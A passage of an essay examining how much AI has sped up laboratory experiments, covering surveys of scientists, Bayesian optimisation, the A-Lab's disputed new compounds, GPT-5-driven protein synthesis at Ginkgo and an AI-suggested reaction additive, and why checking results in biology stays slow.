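The comparison with hidden fingers is unfair, because the laws of physics do determine how a known tool and a known surface react. Chemists routinely apply the most accurate methods to small molecules, so the company's head overstates the limits of the calculations when he writes that these methods can't handle anything bigger than helium. For a few dozen light atoms, a slow, accurate calculation can supply some of the data that laboratory experiments haven't. An AI could use such calculations to choose reactions with wide margins, as Blue and colleagues did with a much cruder calculation.

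The commenters also disagreed about how fast the remaining laboratory work could go. One gave a 50% chance that superintelligences will develop some kind of powerful nanofactory, but only about 5% that it will be diamondoid. He thought a million superintelligences, with a cooperative country working for them, could probably develop a nanofactory within a few years and might build an automated laboratory in one or two. titotal doubted this, since people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment, and building such a laboratory could take longer than a year.

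The commenter added that someone in 1600 would have thought aeroplanes impossible because nobody then could build one. titotal replied that a person who said aeroplanes were at least 100 years away would have been right. Research is much faster now, so the time aeroplanes took is a poor guide to how long an AI would need. But even a designer who never makes a mistake would have to build the first machine that places atoms quickly with machines that place them slowly.

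## What AI has done to the pace of laboratory work

Many scientists already use AI, so we can ask whether their experiments have become fewer, cheaper or faster. In September 2026, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published *AI in Science*, a study of how scientists use it (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). The study combines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of 2,690 specialised models such as AlphaFold 2, and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists surveyed said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

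The gains have been smaller in the laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Nearly nine in ten of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

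A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even when AI speeds up experiments. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test all ten. If AI raises these numbers to 30 and 15, the laboratory tests 50% more than before, but its backlog grows by 15 a month. The size of the backlog also doesn't measure the quality of the hypotheses. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, says in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the study did not examine their quality, though he thinks many are worth considering.

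The Gemini data have a similar gap, since they record what scientists ask an AI to do but not what happens in the laboratory afterwards. The survey relies on the scientists' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Hall adds that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that many scientists have more ideas than they can test, but weak evidence about how much AI has changed the experiments. Laboratories that let AI choose the experiments provide more direct evidence.

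### How a program chooses the next experiment

In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. Choosing well matters because even a simple problem has too many options to test them all. A mixture of ten ingredients, each at one of five concentrations, has 5¹⁰ possible versions, or almost ten million.

A common way to choose is Bayesian optimisation. The program assumes that similar conditions give similar results. From the experiments so far, it predicts a result *μ* for every untested condition, with an uncertainty *σ* that is larger for conditions unlike any it has tried. It then calculates how much each option would improve on the best result so far, *b*, on average, counting a result that falls short of *b* as no improvement. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, this expected improvement is:

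(*μ* − *b*) Φ(*z*) + *σ* φ(*z*), where *z* = (*μ* − *b*)/*σ*

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the area under the curve to the left of *z*.

Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature at which a reaction gives the highest yield. The best yield so far is 50%, at 60 °C. With invented predictions for three other temperatures, the program calculates:

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (percentage points) | Expected improvement (percentage points) |
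|---|---|---|---|
| 45 °C | 38% | 4 | Less than 0.01 |
| 65 °C | 52% | 2 | 2.2 |
| 80 °C | 45% | 12 | 2.7 |

The program chooses 80 °C, even though it predicts a lower yield there than at 60 °C, because it has so little data on high temperatures that the yield could be much higher than predicted. Suppose the yield is only 41%. The program then lowers its predictions for temperatures around 80 °C, and the most promising temperatures are now between 60 °C and 80 °C. If it predicts a yield of 53% at 68 °C with an uncertainty of 3 points, the expected improvement there is 3.2 points, so it might test that temperature next.

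This can save many experiments when results change smoothly, but it works less well when they change abruptly. The program also searches only the options it has been given. A large language model can suggest an ingredient that nobody listed, which is one reason to let it design experiments.

### The A-Lab's new compounds

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. In a 2023 paper in Nature, its developers reported that in 17 days it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray instrument measured the products. When a recipe failed, the software used thermodynamic data and its earlier results to choose another.

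Crystals scatter X-rays in patterns that depend on how their atoms are arranged. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's patterns and concluded in 2024 that it had not discovered any new materials. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random. The predicted compounds, like GNoME's, had a fixed place for every atom. Ordered and disordered crystals can produce similar patterns, and the A-Lab's automated analysis could not reliably tell them apart. Nature later corrected the A-Lab paper, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026).

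The robots had made real samples, and the main mistake was in interpreting them. Leeman and colleagues found the mistake in data the laboratory had already collected, so a more capable AI might have avoided it without another experiment, or worked out which samples needed a second measurement. The case supports Amodei's view that intelligence can get more out of each experiment, but it also shows that counting experiments is a poor way to measure progress. Coley argues that an autonomous laboratory should be judged by how effectively it speeds up learning.

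Sisson reports that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. But a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can still stop it at night. The system then alerts a graduate student, who logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

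### Thirty thousand ways to make a protein

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used an autonomous laboratory to improve cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins outside living cells by mixing DNA, amino acids and other ingredients with lysate, the contents of broken-up cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, and robots in Boston tested them on plastic plates with 384 small wells. The companies wanted to make a green fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible.

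Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report six rounds of experiments over six months. They count 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates in those rounds, and elsewhere give a total of 36,000 on more than 580 plates. The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and made 27% more protein per litre.

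It is hard to tell how much of this was due to GPT-5. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the lysate. They also gave GPT-5 access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. The fourth round was much better than the third, but nobody can separate the effects of these changes because they were all made at once.

Lysate and DNA, which made up over 90% of the previous recipe's cost, also complicate the comparison. The new recipes used less of both, but the laboratory's standard protocol fixed those amounts while GPT-5 varied the other ingredients. The published figures imply that lysate and DNA account for about four fifths of the drop in cost per litre. GPT-5 still deserves some credit for finding mixtures that made more protein with less of the expensive ingredients, though the better lysate probably helped too.

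The project is also weak evidence that AI reduces the number of experiments. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, based on an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, attributes the result to running experiments around the clock and sharing data among many parallel hypotheses, rather than to GPT-5 being smarter than scientists. Smith and colleagues do not compare GPT-5 with Bayesian optimisation on the same task, so a simpler program might have needed more tests or fewer. In the first three rounds, another AI model scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, so it is unclear whether the scores helped.

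### Repairs that people had to make

At first, identical mixtures on the same plate often gave results that varied by more than 40%. GPT-5 pointed out the problem in its notes, but Ginkgo's staff had to fix it. They diluted some ingredients so the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. The typical variation dropped to 17%.

This repair greatly reduced the number of experiments needed. Assuming the errors are independent, measuring a mixture's average yield with a typical error of 5% takes 64 copies of the mixture when their yields vary by 40%, but only 12 when they vary by 17%. Even an AI that chose mixtures perfectly would have benefited from better dispensing.

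Smith and colleagues found serious design mistakes by GPT-5 on only two of 480 plates. On one, GPT-5 had specified more liquid than the protocol allowed. On the other, a unit-conversion error left the wells with only two sugars besides the standard ingredients, and the mixtures made no protein.

How well the new recipes worked also depended on the container and the protein. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the wells the robots used, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture there. When the team used another of the best recipes to make 12 other proteins, a standard test detected only six, although a more sensitive one detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the results may not apply to other proteins and that the laboratory still needed experienced people.

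### An unexpected additive

In June 2026, OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one announced a result that depended more on a good idea. They had asked GPT-5.4 to improve an important type of chemical reaction, without specifying which. *GPT发AI原创新成果了* (听雨, 2026) reports that the model generated and ranked thousands of research plans, and that scientists chose four of the highest-ranked to test.

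One plan concerned Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen. It usually gives low yields with primary sulfonamides, part of a family of compounds found in cancer and antibacterial drugs. GPT-5.4's suggestion to add a mild oxidant such as TEMPO surprised the chemists. In laboratory tests of ten oxidants, TEMPO stood out.

Molecule.one's robots ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds, which would take a chemist running three every working day about 13 years. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions with a yield above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists then repeated 14 of the reactions by hand. The yield improved in 11 of them and at least doubled in eight. People had overruled the AI's choice of solvent because they feared the solvent would react with the strong oxidants used for comparison.

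Two rounds is very few, which matters if each round takes days or weeks. A good suggestion from GPT-5.4 may well have replaced a long search for the right kind of additive. But the project still needed thousands of reactions to find good conditions and learn which compounds they worked for.

### Checking a proof and checking a protein

Progress has been much faster in fields where a computer can check the answer. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including one with a $1 million prize, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It has also done very long calculations in theoretical physics. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to do a calculation in his former field that had seemed to require too much computing, and Claude did it within a month.

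*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) attributes the difference to how answers can be checked. In mathematics and programming, an AI can generate many candidate answers and check each one immediately at almost no cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Suppose one in 10,000 of an AI's ideas is right. A computer that checks one idea per second can check 10,000 in less than three hours. A laboratory that tests 100 ideas a day needs 100 days. If the laboratory's test never rejects a good idea but wrongly approves 5% of the bad ones, the laboratory ends up with about 500 false successes and one real one. Retesting these would leave about 25 false successes, and a third test would leave about one, provided that the errors are independent.

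The same contrast exists within biology. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), an AI model took less than four weeks to make more than 30 programs for predicting and designing biological molecules run about four times faster on average. A computer can check such work by comparing the new program's speed and predictions with the old one's. But to find out which new protein designs work, Anthropic is sponsoring a competition that includes laboratory tests of over 5,000 of them. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* likewise describes laboratory tests that OpenAI needed to see whether the models' proteins would bind to their targets.

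### Which delays automation could remove

Some of the delay exists only because laboratories are not yet fully automated. Instruments from different manufacturers often can't communicate, and connecting them typically takes weeks or months. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a shared system that reduces this to hours or minutes. The system also lets AI agents run several instruments at once and sometimes recover from hardware errors without help. If it works widely, fewer students will have to deal with robot failures at night.

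The Ginkgo project lasted six months, but its mixtures usually needed only 20 hours to react. Six rounds in a row would therefore take about five days, or longer in practice because the robots couldn't test every plate in a round at once. Even so, most of the six months probably went on preparation, repairs and waiting for equipment, all of which better automation could shorten.

Automation alone does not shorten the 20 hours. The improved Chan–Lam reaction takes 18 hours, according to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*. A chemist might find a faster reaction, or a measurement after one hour that predicts the final result. Such shortcuts are harder to find for experiments on animals, and harder still for the osteoporosis trials described earlier. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who has built AI systems for research, told Hall that the experiments people can automate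 today are mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much more difficult.

Robots also don't make each test more informative. A correct proof covers every case of a theorem, but 14 successful reactions don't guarantee that the fifteenth will work, and a drug that works in a dish may fail in a patient. Better theories can help people generalise from fewer tests, but people can rely on a theory only after it has predicted results correctly. This difference between mathematics and biology is likely to last much longer than the shortage of robots.

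The molecular machine should be easier to test than a drug, because it only has to work in a beaker. However, Coley writes that today's autonomous laboratories work well only within a well-defined set of experiments they are equipped to run, and that they still have trouble handling sticky powders and thick liquids. Machines made of familiar proteins might fit within those limits, but Drexler's stiff machinery would not, because no existing autonomous laboratory can place atoms reliably.
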